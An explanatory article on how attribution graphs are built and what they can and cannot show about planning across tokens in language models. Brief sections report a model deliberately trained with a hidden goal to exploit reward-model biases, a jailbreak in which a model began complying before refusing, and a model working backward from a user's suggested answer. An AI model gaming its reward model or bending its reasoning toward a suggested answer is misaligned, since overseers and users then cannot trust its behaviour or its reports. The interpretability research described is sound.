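# What attribution graphs can and cannot show about planning across many tokens

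## How a language model writes and how an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude, produced one piece of output from one fixed input. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced these graphs in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms people can follow. The best-known result from this work is evidence of planning. On some prompts for rhyming verse, the graphs pointed to a representation of the rhyme word before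 the model had written the line that ends in it. How strongly such a result supports a claim of planning depends on what goes into a graph, which in turn depends on how a language model produces text.

### The writing loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lindsey and colleagues open their case studies with the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues reported in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that the small open model Gemma-2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44 percent on a reworded version, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The next most likely tokens were "not" at 8 percent, "the"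 at 5, "Texas" at 4 and "Fort" at a little under 4.

The forward pass ends with that list. A much simpler procedure then picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The next forward pass takes the longer text as its input, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. Text produced this way is called sampled text.

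A model's internal activity at each position in the text depends only on that position and earlier ones. The activity at "Dallas" therefore stays the same when more tokens follow, and software usually stores it instead of computing it again. Later passes can use it, so something the model represents early could in principle affect a word many tokens later.

### Inside one forward pass

The models discussed here are transformers, networks in which attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Each position in the text then has a residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does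 no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear operation (multiplying by fixed numbers and adding) and adds its result back in.

MLP layers work within a single position. They consist of neurons, units with a nonlinear response, and they supply much of the network's nonlinearity. Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each contains several attention heads that operate side by side, and the output of one head at position $i$ is

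$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$, learned in training, determine what the head moves. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, which determines how much position $i$ reads from each earlier position $j$. The head calculates these weights separately by comparing the streams at the two positions and turning the scores into weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that where a head reads from is separable from what it moves, and attribution graphs use this separation.

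Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalises it by dividing it by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

In the Dallas prompt, the final position holds the word "is", which by itself gives no information about Texas. The information that raises the logit of "Austin" has to reach that position from "Dallas" and "capital", and only attention can move it there.

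### Transcoders: replacing neurons with features

Neurons make poor units for a diagram of the computation because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build their graphs from features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often represent a recognisable concept.

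The features come from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. It receives the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, by way of a long list of features of which nearly all are zero on any given token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write the standard version, here with slightly different letters, as

$$a = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}.$$

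The MLP's input is $x$, its true output is $y$, the prediction of that output is $\hat{y}$, and the features' activations are $a$. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{enc}$), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{dec}$), which it adds to the output. The function $f$ turns a feature's raw input, its preactivation, into a nonnegative activation. A common choice is JumpReLU, which gives zero below a threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used on the open Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer.

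Ameisen and colleagues went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so that the prediction for layer $\ell$ sums over every layer up to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

Training minimises two quantities together. One is the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers. The other is a sparsity penalty,

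$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

which rises with each active feature $i$ but levels off, so that a very strongly active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one. The researchers set $\lambda$ and $c$ by hand. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which on average 235 are active at a token.

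The cross-layer design shortens explanations. Many models amplify the same concept at layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders show each round as a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features of the first layer. But a cross-layer transcoder has far more decoder weights. They estimated that one with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take roughly 210 hours of computation on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. One with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

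Training does not label features, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes most. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, while those in late layers tend to promote particular words and get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

### The local replacement model

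Swapping the transcoder's features in for all the MLP layers produces the replacement model. Its attention layers run as usual. Because the transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly, the replacement model's output can drift away from the original's. For a chosen prompt, three further steps remove the drift:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and position, record the error term $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and add it back as a constant.
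2. Record the attention patterns from the same run and hold them fixed.
3. Do the same with the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream.

The result is the local replacement model. On this one prompt, it reproduces all the original model's activations and logits exactly because, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss.

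A second purpose of freezing the attention patterns and the denominators is to make one feature's influence on another linear. For example, a "Texas" feature at the position of "Dallas" can influence a "say Austin" feature at "is". The Texas feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream at "Dallas", and an attention head carries part of that stream to "is". In the original model, the share that the head carries depends nonlinearly on the streams themselves, so a change in the Texas feature would change both what the head carries and how much of it. The division by the stream's size and the MLP layers along the way are also nonlinear.

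The local replacement model removes all of these obstacles. If the head gave "Dallas" a weight of 0.3 on this prompt, that weight is now fixed at 0.3, and the denominators are fixed too. Features and error terms replace the MLPs, and any influence that passes through a third feature counts as two separate links. The direct link from the Texas feature to the "say Austin" feature therefore involves only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Doubling the Texas feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to the "say Austin" feature's preactivation, and contributions from different sources add up. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold at each feature, between its preactivation and its activation.

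These figures are exact, but only for this prompt. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the attention weights, the denominators and the error terms, so the researcher has to measure them again and build a new graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it farther away.

### Nodes, edges and the trace back from the output

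The graph has four types of node:

- **Token embeddings**, one for each token of the prompt.
- **Features**, one for each feature that is active at a given position.
- **Error nodes**, one for each error term. They affect other nodes, but nothing in the graph leads into them.
- **Output nodes**, one for each candidate next token that the researcher wants to explain. The software of Hanna and colleagues takes the most probable candidates until they cover 95 percent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

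An edge runs from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$, and the target is always a feature or an output. When the source is a feature, the edge's weight is the source's activation times a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

With invented numbers: if the Texas feature has an activation of 5 and its linear weight to "say Austin" is 0.4, the edge has a weight of 2. The linear weight is the amount by which the target's preactivation would rise for each unit of source activation, with everything nonlinear held fixed. For a cross-layer transcoder it is

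$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J^{\,\ell \to \ell_t}\, u_t ,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $u_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ collects every route from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector as it is, and a step through an attention head multiplies it by $\alpha_{ij} W_O W_V$. The sum over layers is there because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers before the target reads, and the edge has to count all of them. Apart from constant offsets, a feature's preactivation equals the sum of its incoming edges, $h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$. The same definition of an edge works with ordinary per-layer transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) carries it over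 to models that take images as well as text.

To calculate the edges, the researcher starts at an output node such as "Austin" and sends a signal backwards through the frozen network, using the same routine that computes gradients in training. One backward pass gives the weights of all the edges into that node. The program repeats this for the influential features, then for the features that feed those, and so on back to the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen stopped at the 7,500 most influential features, and attribution took from a few seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter one.

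### Pruning, grouping and the Dallas graph

Even on a short prompt, the number of edges can run into the millions. Pruning cuts the graph down to the parts that most affect the output. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues takes the absolute values of the edge weights and rescales them so that the edges into each node sum to one. Call the resulting table $M$. A path's strength is the product of the entries along it, and the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

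$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output logits, weighting each logit by its probability, and keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence. It then keeps the edges between those nodes that carry about 98 percent of the remaining influence. The authors call both thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to make the graphs readable. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold.

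Hundreds of nodes often remain, and many have nearly the same role, so researchers merge related features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one unit because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline that automates some of this work by using language models to label and group the features, tried out on 15 reference graphs.

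In the grouped graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" promote a "say a capital" group. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues read this as two-step reasoning inside a single forward pass, first from the city to its state and then from the state to its capital, though they found a more direct shortcut operating alongside it.

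Hanna and colleagues rebuilt the graph on Gemma-2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features, and their annotated version shows where in the text each step happens. The Texas group has six features, all at "Dallas", from layers 4 to 20. The "capital" group has five features, at the word "capital". The four features that promote the names of capital cities are at the final "is". So the step from Dallas to Texas happens at the word "Dallas", and attention heads then carry the result to the end of the prompt.

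This kind of graph describes the local replacement model and is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers can test it with an intervention, a deliberate change to the original model's internal activity. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the activity of the Texas features fell, while that of "say a capital" changed little. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The same swap worked on Gemma-2 2B. On the reworded prompt, the probability of "Sacramento" rose to 30 percent and that of "Austin" fell from 44 percent to 9 percent.

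### Who makes attribution graphs now

Anthropic still uses the method on its own models. It experimented with attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card, the safety report published with that model. Outsiders cannot repeat such work on Claude, because building a graph requires the model's weights and a transcoder trained for that model.

Anyone can build attribution graphs for open models. In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes, prunes and displays graphs, and lets users change feature activations and see how the output changes. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski led its development in the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Decode Research connected it to the website Neuronpedia, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Visitors to Neuronpedia can type in a prompt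 and get a graph without writing code. The package's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, lists ready-made transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B, the Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters and the Gemma-3 models up to 27 billion. Most of these are per-layer transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen used the library to study planning in Qwen-3.

Other groups supply what circuit-tracer leaves out, mainly the training of transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, the non-profit research group EleutherAI has a library for training cross-layer transcoders on modest hardware. Draye, Palit and colleagues released another in *CLT-Forge* (2026) and used it to train a transcoder with 65,536 features for each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2 1B, which took 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors. The most recent work on the architecture, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), proposes a different way of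 distributing active features across layers.

The OpenMOSS project has added a type of node for attention to its attribution graphs, computed using a trained replacement for the attention layers alongside the transcoders. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) that Neuronpedia can now generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and demonstrated this with the Dallas prompt.

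## Stating the planning claim and choosing the token to explain

Whether a language model planned a word depends on what one means by planning, and the research papers do not all mean the same thing. The standard example is a couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A researcher who suspects that the model already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it wrote "His", could be making any of four claims:

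1. The word is decodable. From the model's internal state at the line break, an observer can predict that the line will end in "rabbit".
2. The model plans forward. That state is a cause of "rabbit" at the end of the line.
3. The model also plans backward. The same state shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to "rabbit".
4. The model sustains a plan. Over a long text it keeps to a goal of this kind, or revises it when the text takes another turn.

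Each claim is stronger than the one above it. The definitions researchers have proposed so far cover nothing stronger than backward planning, since each concerns a single future word or concept.

### Why decoding is not enough

To find out whether a word is decodable, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations at one position and predicts something about the later text. Hanna and Ameisen explain why a successful probe is weak evidence of planning. If a model always prints the same token, or prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many upcoming tokens from its activations. Neither task requires planning, because each token follows from the one before. Earlier research had also shown that probes pick up information the model never uses.

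Hanna and Ameisen backed this argument with an experiment. Zhichen Dong and colleagues had trained probes to predict properties of a story before the model began to write it, and had taken the probes' success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Their probes used the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first.

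They then replaced the model's state at that last token, at all layers, with its state from another prompt that had led to a different animal. If the decoded information had determined the choice, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change. Hanna and Ameisen concede that a plan spread over several parts of the model's state could survive such a swap. They still doubt that the models planned here, because the words before the animal were generic. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but the same adjectives would fit many other animals.

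Rhyme gives a cleaner test, since the end of the first line restricts the end of the second. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies couplets in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and uses separate terms for the two kinds of evidence. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there much better than at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its state with one from a run heading for a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme.

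The largest model in each family had a clear probe signal at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced the state there at all layers, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes often, in 67 percent of completions. The figure was 1 percent for Qwen3-32B, 2 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and at most 7 percent for any other model. Ma and Rui suggest that a probe might succeed anyway if the line break attends strongly to the word before it, because it would then pick up information about the rhyme whether or not the model uses that information later.

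Causal evidence can also mislead if it comes from the wrong position. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most of these models, including in 76 percent of completions from Qwen3-32B. That word meets the definition of a causally active planning site, but a model with no plan would behave the same way if it attended back to the word only when it reached the end of its own line. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence because the rhyme word is not written there, so the effect must come from something the model computed or copied in advance.

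### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning, meaning planning that the model does not write out, by what an internal representation causes. Given an input of $n$ tokens, the model must have a representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to output $t$ at some position $n+k$, with $k > 1$.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, in other words wording into which $t$ fits.

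The requirement that $k$ be greater than 1 excludes the next token, which the present state causes in every model, planning or not.

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the forward condition, but the backward condition also requires the Austin representation to cause the word "is". This is unlikely, because anyone can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas.

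A model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where the article depends on the noun. A model that writes "an" for that reason must already have some representation of "accountant", or at least of a word that begins with a vowel sound. A correct noun alone is weaker evidence of planning. When asked how many animals remain after some have left, the smaller Qwen-3 models often produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the answer to choose the verb.

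Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose criteria that a program can largely check by itself. They take features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. Suppose the model is about to write the token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. A feature at an earlier position counts as a planning feature if it passes two tests:

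- **Future-token encoding:** $y_m$ is among the tokens that the feature most directly promotes. In the examples they report, this means the top ten.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature from the model's state and generating the text again changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

In one case studied by Nainani and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B wrote Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The correct code needs the index 1, because Python counts from 0. Eight tokens before the model wrote that "1", it had to choose between a comma, which leaves room for a sorting rule, and a closing bracket. A feature that promotes "1" was already active. When they suppressed it, the model closed the bracket and never wrote the "1".

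A feature that promotes $y_m$ but has a causal effect only at the step just before $y_m$ counts as improvisation. A feature that promotes no future token counts as "neither". A case counts as "can't say" if the planned token is already in the prompt or the intervention turns the output into nonsense. On the carrot couplet, Gemma-2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed both tests at any word of the line. Features promoting "habit" had a causal effect only at the very end. The line rhymes as well as Claude's, so a reader could not tell from the text which model had planned.

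A state that fixed the rhyme early but left the words in between alone would count as forward planning for Hanna and Ameisen, but not as planning for Nainani and colleagues, who require some of those words to change. Hanna and Ameisen are stricter about how the words change, because the change must prepare for $t$. This requirement matters in practice because, when they pushed the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, both the last word and the words before it changed, but the new wording made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old wording had.

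Goals that come from the user are another point of difference. Lindsey and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to work out cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, with the user suggesting that the result was 4. The model gave 0.8 as the cosine, and the graph showed that it had worked back from 4. They present this as a second example, besides the couplet, of a model reasoning backwards from a goal. But the 4 was already in the prompt, so the criteria of Nainani and colleagues would put the case under "can't say". The case is good evidence that a target can shape an earlier step, but no evidence that the model set the target itself.

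### One graph explains one next-token probability

All these definitions concern at least two moments in the text, an early state and a later word. An attribution graph covers only one forward pass. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each forward pass computes one factor of this product, given all earlier tokens. The graph for a target token $y_t$ decomposes the logit behind that one factor. Tokens the model sampled earlier enter the graph as embeddings with no incoming edges, as if the user had typed them.

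An invented example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose a line of verse can begin with either of two words. The model picks the first with probability 0.6, after which the line ends in "rabbit" with probability 0.7. It picks the other with probability 0.4, after which "rabbit" has a probability of only 0.2. Before the line begins, the probability that it will end in "rabbit" is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50.$$

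If the model writes the more likely opening and then "rabbit", the graph for "rabbit" explains the 0.7 but not why the model wrote that opening. The other branch does not appear in the graph.

Now add a state at the line break that works only by favouring the first opening, and suppose that strengthening it raises the probability of that opening from 0.6 to 0.9. The overall probability of "rabbit" rises to $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.65$. The state makes "rabbit" more likely by making the line lead up to it, as backward planning is supposed to do. But it would be missing from the graph for "rabbit", because the probability of "rabbit" after the first opening is still 0.7. Only a graph for the opening word could reveal it. A state that raised the 0.7 and had no effect on the opening would be forward planning without backward planning, and would appear only in the graph for "rabbit".

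The real couplet has the same kind of gap. After "His hunger was like a starving", the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81 percent and "habit" 19 percent. But when Lindsey and colleagues had the model write the whole second line 500 times, only 22 percent of the lines ended in "rabbit", while 34 percent ended in "habit" and another 34 percent in "it". The famous line came from taking the most probable token at every step. The graph for "rabbit" explains its 81 percent probability given the words already written in that line.

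A graph can have several output nodes, all of them candidates for the same position. With the usual 95 percent cut-off, a graph at the end of this line would have nodes for both "rabbit" and "habit". The software that Hanna and Ameisen used measures each candidate's logit against the average over the vocabulary. A feature that raises "rabbit" and "habit" equally therefore gets full credit in the explanation of "rabbit", even though it doesn't make either word more likely than the other. They saw this problem in their own graphs for "a" and "an". Only a modest share of the influence passed through the planning features, probably because much of it came from features that signal the need for an article and raise both forms.

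The term "attribution graph" has a second meaning. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), the nodes are the tokens of the prompt and response, and the edges connect tokens across the whole response. Such a graph covers many sampled tokens but contains no features.

### The two graphs of the rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues initially expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then choosing a last word that fits both the meaning and the rhyme. If so, the graph would show features for the rhyme and features for the meaning jointly promoting "rabbit" at the final position.

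They built the first graph for the target token "rabbit", with the text up to "starving" as the prompt. Traced from the beginning of the text to the end, the main path is as follows:

1. At "it", the last word of the first line, features for the rhyming sound are active ("eet", "it" or "et").
2. They activate features for whole candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline token that ends the first line.
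3. The candidate features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at "starving", the last token of the prompt.
4. The "say rabbit" features raise the logit of "rabbit".

The full graph also has features for smaller pieces of sound, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". The candidate words are active before the line has begun, which is evidence against pure improvisation. A poem about a carrot might activate "rabbit" without any plan, but it is much less likely to activate "habit", and the graph has edges from the rhyme features to both words.

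The features for planned words appear to be the ordinary features for those words, the same ones that are active when the model reads about rabbits, so nothing in the features themselves marks them as plans. Hanna and Ameisen found the same with "accountant" in Qwen-3. The label "planned word" therefore depends on where a feature is active and what it leads to, and an active "rabbit" feature at a newline would not be enough to justify the label.

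The evidence so far concerns forward planning. The six words between the newline and "rabbit" are fixed inputs in this graph, so it cannot show how the model chose them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a second graph to explain the token "like", using the text up to "His hunger was" as the prompt. The "rabbit" features on the newline also appear in this graph, where they promote a group of features that are active before comparisons ending in a noun, and these promote "like". The researchers interpret this as the model working backward from "rabbit" to a phrase that could plausibly end in it.

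Later tokens do not alter activity at earlier positions, so the state at the newline is identical in both forward passes. The "rabbit" features there have the same activations and the same causes in both graphs, and only their onward connections differ. The same state therefore contributes to "like" in one pass and to "rabbit", three tokens later, in the other.

Neither graph shows that "like" helped to bring about "rabbit". Showing that would require comparing how likely "rabbit" is after different wordings, and each graph is tied to a single wording. The second graph shows that a "rabbit" feature raises the logit of "like", but this effect might in principle reflect only an association between animals and similes. Lindsey and colleagues tested their reading by suppressing the "rabbit" features, and the line then ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The graphs they present in detail cover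 two of the line's seven words. They chose "like" because the sentence could turn towards either ending after "His hunger was".

The choice of target token limits what a graph can reveal about planning. Starting from the planned word can reveal forward planning, while starting from an earlier word can reveal backward planning. In their "a" and "an" task, Hanna and Ameisen started from the article, before the planned noun appeared. In their couplets, they started from the rhyme word, so they needed other experiments to test whether the rhyme had shaped the line. Nainani and colleagues always start from the next token and look for features that promote a later one. As they acknowledge, this approach assumes that a plan for a later word leaves a trace in the computation of the current one.

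### Tokens that stand in for longer decisions

A rhyme word is a convenient target because a single token determines whether the line rhymes. But many decisions that researchers care about, such as whether to refuse a request, take a whole response to carry out. For these, Lindsey and colleagues often use one token as a proxy, usually the first word of the relevant passage.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement that recommends cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Anthropic trained the model to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues regard the graph for the initial "I" as a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse. That graph does not cover the rest of the response, such as the reasons the model gives.

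A token can be a misleading proxy for a decision that could be worded in more than one way. In one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the model began to comply and then started its next sentence with "However, I cannot". Features for harmful requests and for the start of a new sentence together promoted "However". Other refusal features suppressed it because they promoted an outright refusal beginning with "I". In a graph for "However", these features count against the target token, so someone who treated the word as equivalent to the decision would wrongly conclude that they work against refusing.

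The word "Remember" comes from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model learned to exploit supposed biases of a reward model, which scores responses during training. One of these biases favoured telling people to call 911 whenever the law came up, and another favoured urging them to vote. After a list of top law schools, the model added: "Remember, if you ever witness a crime, it's important to call 9-1-1". Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for "Remember", where the topic changes. Features for reward-model biases and features for law together promoted features for phrases like "remember" and "by the way".

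The same graph contained features for reporting something to the authorities and features for encouraging people to vote. This fits the model's behavior in 50 samples from this point, in which 42 percent of the continuations mentioned 911 and 56 percent urged the user to vote. "Remember" could introduce either topic. It had a probability of 32 percent, and the model could also change the subject with openings such as "By the way", so the graph explains one way of starting the digression. It is good evidence that the hidden goal caused the change of topic, but much weaker evidence about which topic would follow.

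The same model tended to follow a requested poem with a rhyme about the task itself, starting "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". The proxy here was "And", which had a probability of 32 percent, while about 48 percent of continuations from that point went on to such a rhyme. Bias features again contributed to the result, through features for adding a note to a text that seems finished.

Even the graph for a well-chosen token may not reveal why the model made a decision. In a medical example, the model had to name one more symptom to ask about, and the token "chest" represented its suggestion of chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Asking about chest pain helps tell the two apart, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had chosen it for that reason.

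### When no single token will do

Lindsey and colleagues say their method fails on reasoning that "can't be boiled down to a single 'crux' token". They write that models often reach a response by reasoning that spans sentences or paragraphs, and that in many cases it is unclear which tokens matter most. A plan for an argument or a long piece of code is likely to be like this, and may contain no word that plays the role "rabbit" plays in the couplet.

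One response is to build a graph for each of several tokens. Lindsey and colleagues did this in the jailbreak example for a short phrase in which the model was already complying. The graphs suggested that simple copying and grammar had produced most of the words, and the researchers found no strong path by which the model considered refusing. The graphs helped explain each word, but they did not explain the model's failure to refuse at that point, because a graph shows the active features behind a token and not why other features stayed inactive.

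Hanna and Ameisen propose replacing the target token with a more general target, a direction in the model's activation space. A researcher could first find a direction that corresponds to an action such as refusing, for example by subtracting the model's average activations when it complies from its average activations when it refuses. The graph would then trace what pushed the model in that direction, whatever word it used. They note that few researchers have tried this. The method would avoid the problem with "However" and "I", but the researcher would have to show that the direction drives the behaviour, and would still have to choose where in the text to measure it.

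The choice of token can matter a good deal. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses attribution graphs to detect mistakes in a model's written reasoning on logic and arithmetic problems. Graphs taken at the last token of a reasoning step detected errors better on nearly all measures than graphs taken at the last token before the step began. The authors suggest that the earlier state may contain signs of intent or planning, while the later one contains the trace of what the model computed. If so, the end of a step may be a poor place to look for a plan, even though it is the better place to detect errors.

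Prompt length also limits the method. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had not scaled it to prompts of more than about a hundred tokens. They attributed this partly to engineering, which others can improve, and partly to the more basic problem that longer prompts can produce graphs with more steps, which are harder to understand. For a claim about planning, the hundred tokens have to include the original request, the position where the plan forms and every word the model wrote between there and the target. The couplet fits easily, with eighteen words up to "starving". The law-school exchange takes up much of the limit, with about fifty words before the change of topic, and a plan formed at the start of an essay and carried out on the next page would not fit.

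## Measuring what the replacement model gets wrong or leaves out

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the language model, so a planning claim that rests on a graph is only as good as the stand-in. The stand-in can be right in one respect and wrong in another, and three questions about it need separate answers:

- **Output agreement:** does the replacement model give the same next token as the original?
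- **Reconstruction:** do the transcoder's features add up to the outputs of the original MLP layers?
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** does the replacement model reach its results by the same internal steps?

The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme means that it chose "rabbit" at the line break and that this internal event caused later ones. A replacement model could reproduce every token and activation of the original and still compute them differently. Evidence for planning therefore depends on mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the replacement model uses the same steps as the original, but this is the hardest of these properties to measure.

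### The figures from March 2025

Ameisen and colleagues measured all three, mostly on a small 18-layer research model. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for that model has 10 million features.

| Question | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 18-layer model | Share of test tokens on which both models have the same most probable token | about 50% |
| Reconstruction | 18-layer model | Normalised error in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers | about 11.5% |
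| Reconstruction | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same | 21.7% |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | 18-layer model | Match between the two models' responses to a perturbation, one layer later | cosine similarity about 0.8, normalised error about 0.4 |

The 50 percent figure is for the full replacement model, in which nothing corrects the transcoder's errors as they pass from layer to layer. It also depends on which tokens were tested. The researchers took short extracts from a public collection of text and kept only tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This removes the easy tokens, on which agreement would probably be higher. The same rule would have excluded "rabbit", which had a probability of 81 percent at the end of the couplet. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a replacement model would agree with Claude 3.5 Haiku on a line of verse.

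The reconstruction figures make the transcoders look slightly more accurate than they are. Normalised error is usually defined as a ratio of squared lengths. On that definition, Haiku's error of 21.7 percent means that the part of the MLP output its transcoder misses is about 0.47 times as long as the output itself, since $\sqrt{0.217} \approx 0.47$. The same calculation gives 0.34 for the 18-layer model. Haiku's transcoder misses more even though it has three times as many features and more of them are active at an average token (235, compared with 88).

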